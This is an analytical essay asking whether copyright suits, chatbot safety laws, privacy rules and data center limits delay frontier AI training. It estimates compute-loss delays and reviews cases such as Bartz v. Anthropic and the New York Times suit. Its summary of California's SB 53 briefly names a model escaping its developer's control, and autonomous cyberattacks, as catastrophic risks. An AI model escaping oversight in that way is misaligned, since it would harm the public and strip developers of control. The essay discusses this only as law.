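# Does regulating AI's present harms slow frontier development?

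## What does it mean to say that rules against present harms slow frontier AI?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Legislatures, courts and local councils have started to apply rules to them about present harms, such as the copying of authors' books into training data, chatbots that talk to teenagers about suicide, and electricity bills that rise when a data center opens nearby. Few of these rules are explicitly intended to delay more capable models. Some opponents of advanced AI hope the rules will delay them anyway, while others expect the largest companies to pay, adapt and continue.

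### What frontier developers need

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from a research group that tracks the industry, lists the five developers with the most computing resources: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI also counts developers that have fewer resources but whose models compete with the best, and the leading Chinese labs meet that standard.

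Developers make models more capable mainly by scaling, which means training and running them with more compute (computing power), data and money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. Developers first gather and clean data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine it for particular kinds of tasks, using less compute and a great deal of human labor. They then build the model into a product, release it and keep updating it. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference.

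Bengio and colleagues describe pre-training as "particularly sensitive" to policies on computing resources or training data. They also report that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used, so a rule that affected only pre-training data would leave developers other ways to improve models.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had chips equal to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later. Over the same period, the power capacity of its data centers rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts (a gigawatt, or GW, is one billion watts). Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. By Epoch AI's count, those four and Meta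 owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. When a county refuses a permit for a data center, the refusal will therefore often directly affect a cloud company with many other sites, and only indirectly the developer that wanted to train there.

Good text is also scarce. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the public internet holds roughly ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and some models already train on nearly that much. Developers also need skilled researchers and engineers, but the rules in dispute here do not restrict whom they hire.

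Money buys most of the rest. Epoch AI put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and training compute and $2.7 billion for inference, with the remainder going to staff and other expenses. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The size of a fine or settlement should be judged against spending on this scale.

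Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller model companies and other users. A rule could therefore shrink the world's supply of compute without shrinking the frontier developers' supply, if they outbid everyone else for what remained. But the share of compute they could win from other users is shrinking. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year while the world total roughly triples. If the top two developers both kept up that pace, they would double their share in about two and a half years.

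### Rules against present harms and rules against catastrophe

US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), which criticizes the media for calling all of them "AI legislation". Present-harm regulation targets harms already occurring: copying, privacy breaches, injury to users, harm to children, pollution, and higher power bills. Catastrophic-risk regulation targets mass-casualty misuse of advanced AI and loss of human control over it. California enacted a law of each kind in the autumn of 2025, two weeks apart.

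California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. It applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes such a chatbot available to people in the state. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not regulate how, when or on how many chips anyone trains a model, and it excludes bots used only for customer service or internal research.

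The catastrophic-risk example, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), applies to developers of broadly capable models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

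The law neither requires a license to train a model nor caps training. A rule's aim is a poor guide to how much it slows development. A law about catastrophe may require documents that a developer can write during training, while an ordinary rule about electricity may keep a building from opening.

Some laws contain both kinds of rule. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have transparency and copyright duties (Article 53), and providers of the most advanced models must also manage "systemic risks" (Article 55). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with both sets of duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

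The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, goes further in mixing present harms with the risk of extinction. Its opening findings include computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Yet the moratorium, a temporary legal halt to approvals or construction, would end only after Congress had also legislated on more everyday matters: job losses, consumers' electricity bills, the climate, local consent, union labor, and government approval of AI products before release. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report from March, gave the bill little chance of passing in either chamber.

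### Five kinds of rule

Five kinds of present-harm regulation come up repeatedly in arguments about the pace of AI, and they touch different parts of a developer's business.

| Kind of rule | Harm at issue | What the rule touches first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright law | Copying of books, articles, images or music without permission or payment | Training data, and money through licenses and settlements |
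| Privacy law | Collection, exposure or misuse of personal information | Training data, records of users' conversations, some product features |
| Product-safety rules | Injury to the people who use a product | The product on sale: its testing, warnings and safeguards |
| Child-protection rules | Harm to minors | Who may use the product, and its settings for young users |
| Limits on data center sites and power | Higher power bills, pollution, noise, heavy water use | Buildings and electricity, and through them compute for both training and inference |

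Copyright law and data center limits directly affect the inputs to pre-training, but only part of privacy law does. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish the personal information developers collect to build a model, the information users reveal while talking to one, and the information police forces or companies gather with AI's help. Rules on the last of these can be strict without affecting any training run. Product-safety and child-protection rules mostly apply once a product has users, when the model behind it already exists.

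Two broad surveys of AI policy and AI risk leave out much of this topic. Curl and Rozenshtein set aside copyright in training material and environmental harm because they study harm from using AI rather than from creating it. Bengio and colleagues covered copyright, privacy and environmental effects in their 2025 edition but dropped them in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier. Both choices are reasonable, but as a result, people who study the frontier give little attention to the rules that most directly affect training inputs.

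### Four things that "slower" can mean

People who say a rule slowed AI down may mean that it delayed frontier training, delayed public release, slowed adoption, or reduced the number of competitors. Only a delay in frontier training is a slowdown of frontier development in the full sense. That delay is the extra time the rule adds before any developer reaches a given level of frontier capability. If a lawsuit sets one developer back three months but a rival reaches the same level on the original date, frontier development has not slowed.

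A later public release doesn't necessarily mean slower development, though the two are easy to confuse because the public sees only releases. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and a safety review keeps it off the market until September. Customers wait six months, but the developer's own staff can use the model from March, including to write code for its successor. California's catastrophic-risk law also distinguishes release from internal use. Under that law, a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to a third party, and large developers must report separately on catastrophic risks from internal use.

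Adoption can lag for years while model training advances quickly. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. A rule that lengthened that wait would matter a great deal to hospitals and patients, but it might not delay the next large training run.

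Compliance costs can push small competitors out of a market or stop them from entering it. California's legislators had this in mind when they wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A firm behind the frontier does not determine when the leaders reach a new level, so its exit does not directly delay them and may even free chips and staff for them to use.

One of these outcomes can lead to another. Fewer customers mean less revenue, and less revenue can mean smaller training runs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that rules on the use of AI burden users first, but that higher compliance costs deter adoption, which can in turn seriously burden model development. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect that companies may sharply cut spending on scaling if revenue disappoints. The link is plausible, but it has to be shown case by case. The loss of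 customers has to be large enough, and last long enough, to change a training budget, and a late product launch or a bankrupt start-up does not show that by itself.

### Side effect or absorption

People who expect delay as a side effect reason that rules against present harms deprive developers of inputs or money they need, which hinders training whether or not lawmakers intended it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) endorsed this effect, saying that the bill "would slow down the development of AI". Opponents of regulation often predict a similar effect but object to it. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, counts projects and products that never appear among the long-run costs of AI regulation, although losing a product does not necessarily delay a frontier model.

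The opposite expectation is that developers will absorb the rules, meaning they will pay for them or adapt to them without changing the pace of frontier training. On this view, the leading developers license the data, settle the lawsuit, add the age check or rent computing capacity in another state, and then train the next model on the date they had planned. A company might lose billions of dollars to a rule and still absorb it if investors or customers cover the loss in time to keep training on schedule.

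The answer matters to people who think that advanced AI could cause human extinction, because many of them now campaign beside people with narrower complaints. Some of those with narrower complaints have also begun to oppose advanced AI itself. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that fights data centers, is one example. Its *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) describes the technology's progress as a threat to the economy, democracy and the planet. In November 2026, 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centers went against the industry. Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks, reads the wider backlash as a demand for a pause on AI development in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), but holds that a moratorium on new data centers "isn't enough". *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real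 Solution* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, argues that blocking construction is a "tempting shortcut" that leaves the work of building democratic oversight undone.

If rules against present harms also slow frontier development, an alliance of this sort gains time for the groups worried about extinction, even when its demands concern power bills or copyright. If developers can comply without slowing down, those groups will have spent money, volunteers and political goodwill on victories that leave the training schedule unchanged. The difference matters less to their partners, because a household that wanted a lower electricity bill or an author who wanted payment can get it either way.

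## How does a legal cost or restriction turn into lost time?

A rule can delay a developer by acting as a price, a limit on quantity or a stop order. Fines, license fees and the salaries of compliance staff are prices, and a company that pays them can carry on as before. A county limits quantity when it refuses a permit for a data center, and a court does so when it bars training on a collection of books. The company then can't get that input from that source at any price. A stop order, such as an injunction or a ban on release, halts an activity until a set date or until the company meets a condition.

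A legal restriction can become a cost. An author's lawsuit may begin with a demand for an injunction and end with the developer paying a license fee. A developer that can't build a data center in one county may rent chips elsewhere for more money.

A legal cost delays frontier development only if three things happen. The company has to take the money from its compute budget rather than from savings or new investment. The smaller budget then has to buy less compute, and the shortfall has to delay the next model.

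### What developers pay for

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the full cost of developing four models (OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra). Computing hardware made up 47–64% of the cost, research staff (including their equity) 29–49%, and energy only 2–6%. Those models are old, and training costs have been rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). But because energy is such a small share, a rule that raises its price has a very different effect from one that blocks access to it. Doubling the price of electricity would have made each of these models 2–6% more expensive to develop, whereas the chips would not have run at all if a utility had refused to connect the site. Cottier and colleagues warned that trouble securing power could cause bottlenecks despite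 its small share of the cost. Their estimates exclude the cost of acquiring training data, including license fees.

Epoch AI has also broken down the total expenses of three developers: MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. The first two are Chinese companies that published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic are based on press reports. In the table, R&D (research and development) compute covers experiments and training.

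| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Staff | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30%, including other costs | Counted under staff |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

OpenAI's leaked accounts look similar. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reports that the company's total costs rose from $12.48 billion in 2024 to $34 billion in 2025. TechSpot attributes $19.18 billion of the 2025 total to research and development and $7.5 billion to the cost of revenue, which is probably mostly inference. A $1 billion fine would have added about 3% to OpenAI's costs that year.

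Only a small part of R&D compute goes into the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at 9.6% of the R&D spending. The rest went on trials at various scales, synthetic data generation, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending. By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI.

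A developer that loses a tenth of its compute doesn't have to shrink its next big training run. In 2024 OpenAI's final training runs took about 7% of its compute spending, so it could have limited free users or put off some experiments instead. But fewer users may mean less revenue, and fewer experiments mean that good ideas arrive later, so the delay might show up in the model after next.

### When a price costs time

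Anthropic's accounts suggest that a leading developer could pay a large fine without cutting its compute budget. The company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini's (2026) report on its share prospectus, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, uses the same prospectus to put the company's money on hand at $131 billion. A $1 billion fine would take less than 1% of that.

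Extra money doesn't easily buy extra compute either. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described an industry that could not buy enough compute to meet demand despite record spending. By May, the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. In the third quarter, Anthropic took on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute, according to Sacra, an investor-research site. That was about half of its compute bill for the quarter.

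This is useful evidence on whether AI companies can absorb added costs, because a 30% rise in the price of their main input is a bigger burden than most fines, and the two companies kept expanding. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Some of that money went to higher prices rather than more chips, so their compute grew more slowly than their spending, but the spending shows that they could find the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) likewise concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth.

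In 2026, the leading companies seem to be shorter of chips and power than of money, so a rule that only costs them money probably won't delay them much. The same rule could put a small developer out of business. MiniMax spent $314 million over nine months, so a $1 billion fine would equal more than two years of its spending at that rate.

The leaders' position could also get worse. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure, with some contracts running for 20 years. These contracts would make it hard for the company to pay a fine by buying less compute. But if revenue fell well short of its plans, they would leave it little money for any other large cost.

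### From lost compute to lost time

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor G each year, and a rule permanently lowers the amount available by a share c. The developer then reaches any given level of compute later than it otherwise would have, by this much:

delay in years = −ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(G)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. After t years, the developer would have G^t times its starting compute without the rule, and (1 − c) × G^t times with it. The delay is the time its compute takes to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − c), which makes up the difference. For example, a developer that loses a tenth of its compute needs about 11% growth to make up the loss, which takes about four weeks if its compute quadruples every year.

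The right value of G depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's figures, updated in November 2026, show that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. That rate is for individual training runs, which have grown partly because developers now train for longer. OpenAI's total compute, which also covers experiments and inference, quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI puts growth in the world's stock of AI compute at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

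| Share of compute lost | Delay at 3.3× a year (world stock) | Delay at 4× a year (OpenAI's total) | Delay at 5× a year (frontier training runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 32 days | 28 days | 24 days |
| 30% | 109 days | 94 days | 81 days |
| 50% | 212 days | 183 days | 157 days |

The delays are short because the industry grows fast. Even a rule that halved a developer's compute would set the developer back only five to seven months.

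The formula also gives a rough upper limit on how far a fine could set a company back. If Anthropic had to pay a $1 billion fine and took all of it from its compute spending of nearly $40 billion a year, it would lose 2.5% of its compute and fall about a week behind. A $10 billion fine paid the same way would put it about two and a half months behind. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it would have no obvious reason to take the money from compute.

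The share c is what the frontier developer loses, which may be much less than what the world loses if the developer outbids other users. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so other users had plenty that it could bid for.

### Why slower growth matters more

After a single cut, a developer's compute grows as fast as before, so the delay stays the same. If a rule lowers the growth rate itself, the delay gets longer every year. Reaching 64 times today's compute takes three years if compute grows fourfold a year and about 3.8 years if it grows threefold, a difference of more than nine months. A single cut would have to remove two-thirds of the developer's compute to cause the same delay. Compute for frontier training runs grows fivefold a year. At that rate, reaching 64 times today's compute takes about 2.6 years, and a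 drop to fourfold growth would add five months.

Among ordinary rules, limits on new data centers are the most likely to lower the growth rate of compute. They reduce the number of chips added each year but don't affect those already running. When compute quadruples in a year, three-quarters of the stock at the end of that year is new. Blocking a tenth of that year's additions therefore lowers the total by 7.5%, a delay of about three weeks, compared with about four weeks if the whole stock were cut by a tenth.

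Now suppose a rule blocks a third of a developer's compute additions every year. The delay depends on how the developer decides what to buy. If its later purchases follow a fixed plan, its stock ends up nearly a third smaller than it would have been, and it reaches the 64-fold level about three and a half months late. If its purchases instead depend on how much compute it already has, because revenue from that compute pays for more, growth falls from fourfold to threefold and the delay is the nine months worked out above.

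There is some evidence for each assumption. Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so losing compute would probably have reduced its revenue. But suppliers also help pay for its expansion. Forlini lists $42 billion in potential financing from the chip company Broadcom alone, and this financing need not fall as soon as revenue does. The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases. Both also assume that the blocked compute never arrives. If a permit comes six months late, the developer falls behind for a while and then catches up. Because the largest sites take about two years to build, the effect of a refusal may not appear until long after the vote.

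Growth in training compute may slow even without regulation. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has been growing about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months aren't economically worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Unless they compensated by using more chips at once, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and training compute would reach the 64-fold level eight months later. But growth in the supply of chips is slowing too. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than the total stock has been growing. If that continued, growth in the stock would fall toward the same rate.

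This makes it harder to tell what effect a rule has had. Someone who compares 2028 with the trend up to 2026 might attribute a slowdown to regulation when it was coming anyway. Each restriction also causes a longer delay, because lost compute takes longer to replace when the industry is growing more slowly. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a 30% cut would cause a delay of nearly five months.

### Stop orders

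A stop order delays work more directly. An injunction that halts a training run for three months makes that run about three months late. The developer as a whole may lose less time, because its other work can continue. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. At that share, an order against a final run would leave the other nine-tenths free for experiments, and the developer could put the idle chips to other uses. A rival outside the court's jurisdiction would lose no time.

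A ban on releasing a finished model would delay later models mainly by cutting off revenue, because the developer's staff could still use the model.

A court could also order a company to destroy a model and train a new one without the disputed material. Epoch AI assumed in its estimate for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, that the final training run took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Repeating such a run would take as long on the same equipment, and less time on newer chips. The company would not have to repeat most of the experiments that taught it how to train the model. Denain and Wu similarly argue that if most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a rival that already knows can get the same result for a fraction of the cost. The order would set the company back much more if the missing material turned out to matter and the second model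 was worse.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats compute as the only thing that improves models, but better algorithms improve them too. Suppose better methods double what developers get out of each chip every year. Fourfold annual growth in compute is then equivalent to eightfold growth, and a 10% cut in compute causes a delay of about 19 days instead of 28. One change of method has already had a large effect: in September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Since then the best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so faster growth in compute does not obviously explain the difference.

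The formula can also understate the delay, because restricting compute can slow algorithmic progress too. Developers need compute to find better algorithms. Most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI, and some innovations help more when a developer trains with more compute.

AI-assisted research could also either shorten or lengthen the delay caused by losing compute. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that its models would help build their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If progress speeds up as a result, any given loss of compute will delay development by fewer days. But AI researchers need chips to run, so a developer that loses compute would also lose part of its research workforce, which was not true when all of its researchers were human.

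The growth rates above measure chips by their raw computing power, but memory and the links between chips also affect how well they run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A rule that held back raw computing power might therefore not hold back the capacity to run agents to the same degree.

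Finally, the formula has no term for data. A developer that can no longer legally train on a body of text still has all its chips. The time it loses depends on how quickly it can license or replace the text and how much worse its models are without it.

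## Has copyright liability held back the training of frontier models?

Copyright is the present-harm rule most likely to take text away from developers, because most modern writing is under copyright. As of August 31, 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's running tally, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), listed 139 suits against AI companies in the United States. Copyright owners filed eight more in November, according to Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026). The suits have cost developers money and changed where some of them get books, but no leading case has yet ended in an order to stop or repeat a frontier training run.

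### What a court can order

Training involves copying, since a developer has to download and store a text before using it to train a model. American law gives copyright owners the exclusive right to make copies, but developers who are sued usually claim fair use, which allows some copying without permission or payment. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. To assess the purpose, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work rather than just replacing it.

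A developer that loses a copyright suit may owe statutory damages, which an owner who registered the copyright in time can claim without proving financial loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Courts count works, not copies, so a novelist whose book appears in five datasets collects only once, but a company that copies an entire library faces damages for every eligible book in it.

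Courts can also issue injunctions and, at the end of a case, order the destruction of infringing copies. But a copyright owner who wins isn't automatically entitled to an injunction. Under the test in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court patent case that courts also apply to copyright, the owner must show that money can't repair the harm and that an injunction wouldn't hurt the public interest. It is harder for a publisher to show that money can't repair the harm if it sells licenses to other AI companies. In March 2025 a federal judge in California refused music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic's use of their lyrics in training, partly because they had not shown irreparable harm.

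### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It had also bought millions of print books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on each of these activities separately. He held that training a language model on books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". Scanning purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with digital ones. But keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, whatever the company later did with them. PYMNTS reports that Alsup likened the authors' worry about the market for books to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" creates competition.

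That left only the piracy for trial, and three authors with a handful of books could not have won much. In July 2025 Alsup certified a class, which allowed them to sue on behalf of everyone who held the copyright to an eligible book in two of the pirate libraries. To be eligible, a book needed a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration. Anthropic asked an appeals court to step in, saying it faced hundreds of billions of dollars in potential damages and up to seven million claimants. The trial was due in December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025). In September the company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion plus interest.

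Once the lawyers had removed duplicates and ineligible titles, about 482,000 books remained. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave final approval on July 20, 2026. AP (2026) reported that the payment was about $3,000 per book and that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of the books. Lawyers for the class receive roughly $101.5 million of the total, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

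Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy or retrain any model. The authors gave up claims only over past conduct. Some owners left the class to sue separately. One group of them, described in Eagle Country's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, wants an injunction and up to $150,000 for each of nearly 500 works. Even a complete victory on damages would bring the group about $75 million.

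### What the class gave up and what Anthropic paid

At the statutory maximum, damages for the same 482,000 books would have been $72.3 billion, 48 times the settlement. The table compares possible awards with Anthropic's total 2025 expenses ($9.7 billion) and the money it had on hand when it filed its share prospectus in October 2026 ($131 billion).

| Damages per book | Total for 482,000 books | Compared with 2025 expenses | Share of money on hand, October 2026 |
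| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $750 (statutory minimum) | $0.36 billion | 4% | 0.3% |
| About $3,000 (settlement) | $1.5 billion | 15% | 1% |
| $30,000 (maximum if not willful) | $14.5 billion | 1.5 times | 11% |
| $150,000 (maximum if willful) | $72.3 billion | 7.5 times | 55% |

In September 2025 the maximum award would probably have ruined Anthropic, since it was more than five times the $13 billion the company had just raised from investors. A year later the statute had not changed, but Anthropic had grown so much that it could have paid the maximum and still had about $59 billion left.

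The settlement now looks small. It equals about 12 days of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or two weeks of its compute spending in the third. Mowshowitz notes that the company has raised $141 billion in all. He explains that the $80.7 billion net loss in the prospectus, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, put in the headline, came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose in value. Cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

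Anthropic also got to pay in four installments over two years, starting with $300 million in the fall of 2025. If it had taken all $300 million from that year's compute budget, the formula in the previous section gives a delay of about 12 days. A trial could have gone much worse, because the verdict would have come before Anthropic had raised most of its money, and new investors would have had to decide whether to invest knowing that their money could go to paying authors.

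### Do competing books count as harm?

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Meta won, but Chhabria's reasoning is much more dangerous to developers than Alsup's. He agreed that training was highly transformative, but argued that a model trained on books can "flood the market" with cheap competing books, which may take readers from human authors without copying a line of anyone's work. Chhabria thought this theory, known as market dilution, would defeat fair use in many cases, but the plaintiffs had hardly argued it and had offered no real evidence for it.

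Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarizes the holding as "usually not fair use" and says Meta won because the plaintiffs' lawyers argued the case poorly. By July 2026 nobody had taken an early appeal on fair use, and the court had scheduled a trial on other issues. One remaining dispute is whether Meta shared pirated books with other people while downloading them, since file-sharing software often uploads and downloads at the same time. McKool Smith, a law firm that follows the case, describes the plaintiffs' attempt to add another claim about those uploads.

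Chhabria also called the suggestion that adverse copyright rulings would stop AI "ridiculous". He wrote that if developers needed the books as badly as they said, they would find a way to pay for them.

On September 29, 2026, an appeals court rejected a fair use defense in a case about a very different system, a search engine for legal research built by the start-up Ross Intelligence. Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 memos as training examples, using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

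The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks the ruling's fair use analysis should also worry companies being sued over generative AI (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). But Ross's system was not generative. It returned passages from existing court opinions, and some law firms dropped Westlaw for it. OpenAI can argue, with some justice, that people don't cancel newspaper subscriptions because a chatbot learned grammar from the articles. The Third Circuit's decisions also don't bind the courts in New York and California that are hearing most of the big cases.

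Another finding in the Ross litigation could hurt frontier developers more. *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, 2026) points out that the trial judge also found harm to a potential market for data to train legal AI. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as market harm. If higher courts disagree with them, each license a developer buys will help the next plaintiff prove that a market exists.

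Ross closed in early 2021, more than five years before the appeal ended, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. Anthropic's settlement covered more than 200 times that number of books, and the company kept growing.

### The New York Times case

The largest undecided case combines suits by news publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The New York Times filed its suit in December 2023. On September 4, 2026, the two companies and the news publishers asked Stein to rule without a trial. He had not ruled by mid-November, when Hendrix wrote *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026), but he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders.

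PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes the motions in detail. The publishers say that OpenAI copied their archives, and that chatbots now answer questions that used to bring readers to news sites. They rely on Chhabria's dilution theory and offer evidence for it. They calculate that generating a million 500-word news-style articles with OpenAI's own service would cost about $6,800. OpenAI replies that its models almost never reproduce an article. Its expert found 24 verbatim passages in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and its economist found no effect of ChatGPT on visits to the publishers' sites.

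The two sides also disagree about what counts as a work, and this could change the damages more than any other question in the case. The Times alone asserts 6,030,928 articles. If each one is a work, statutory damages run from $4.5 billion to about $900 billion. OpenAI would rather count each issue of the newspaper as one work. The articles date from 1928 to 2024, when the Times published at most about 35,400 daily issues, which would lower the range to between $27 million and $5.3 billion. Both ranges are too high if some articles never entered a training set, and by OpenAI's account the publishers' experts trace only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in the whole case to training.

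Stein could also split the question, as Alsup did. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the foundation thinks training was probably fair use but fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably is not. OpenAI would lose part of a product under such a ruling, but its training would not be affected.

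### Germany and Britain

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other on whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs from simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorized the lyrics and that this amounted to copying. German law allows copying texts to analyze them, but the court found that this exception did not cover memorization. It ordered OpenAI to stop and to pay damages. The judgment was open to appeal. A developer can try to comply by blocking the lyrics in a chatbot's answers, but that doesn't remove them from the model. The court's reasoning could require retraining if it were applied to many more works.

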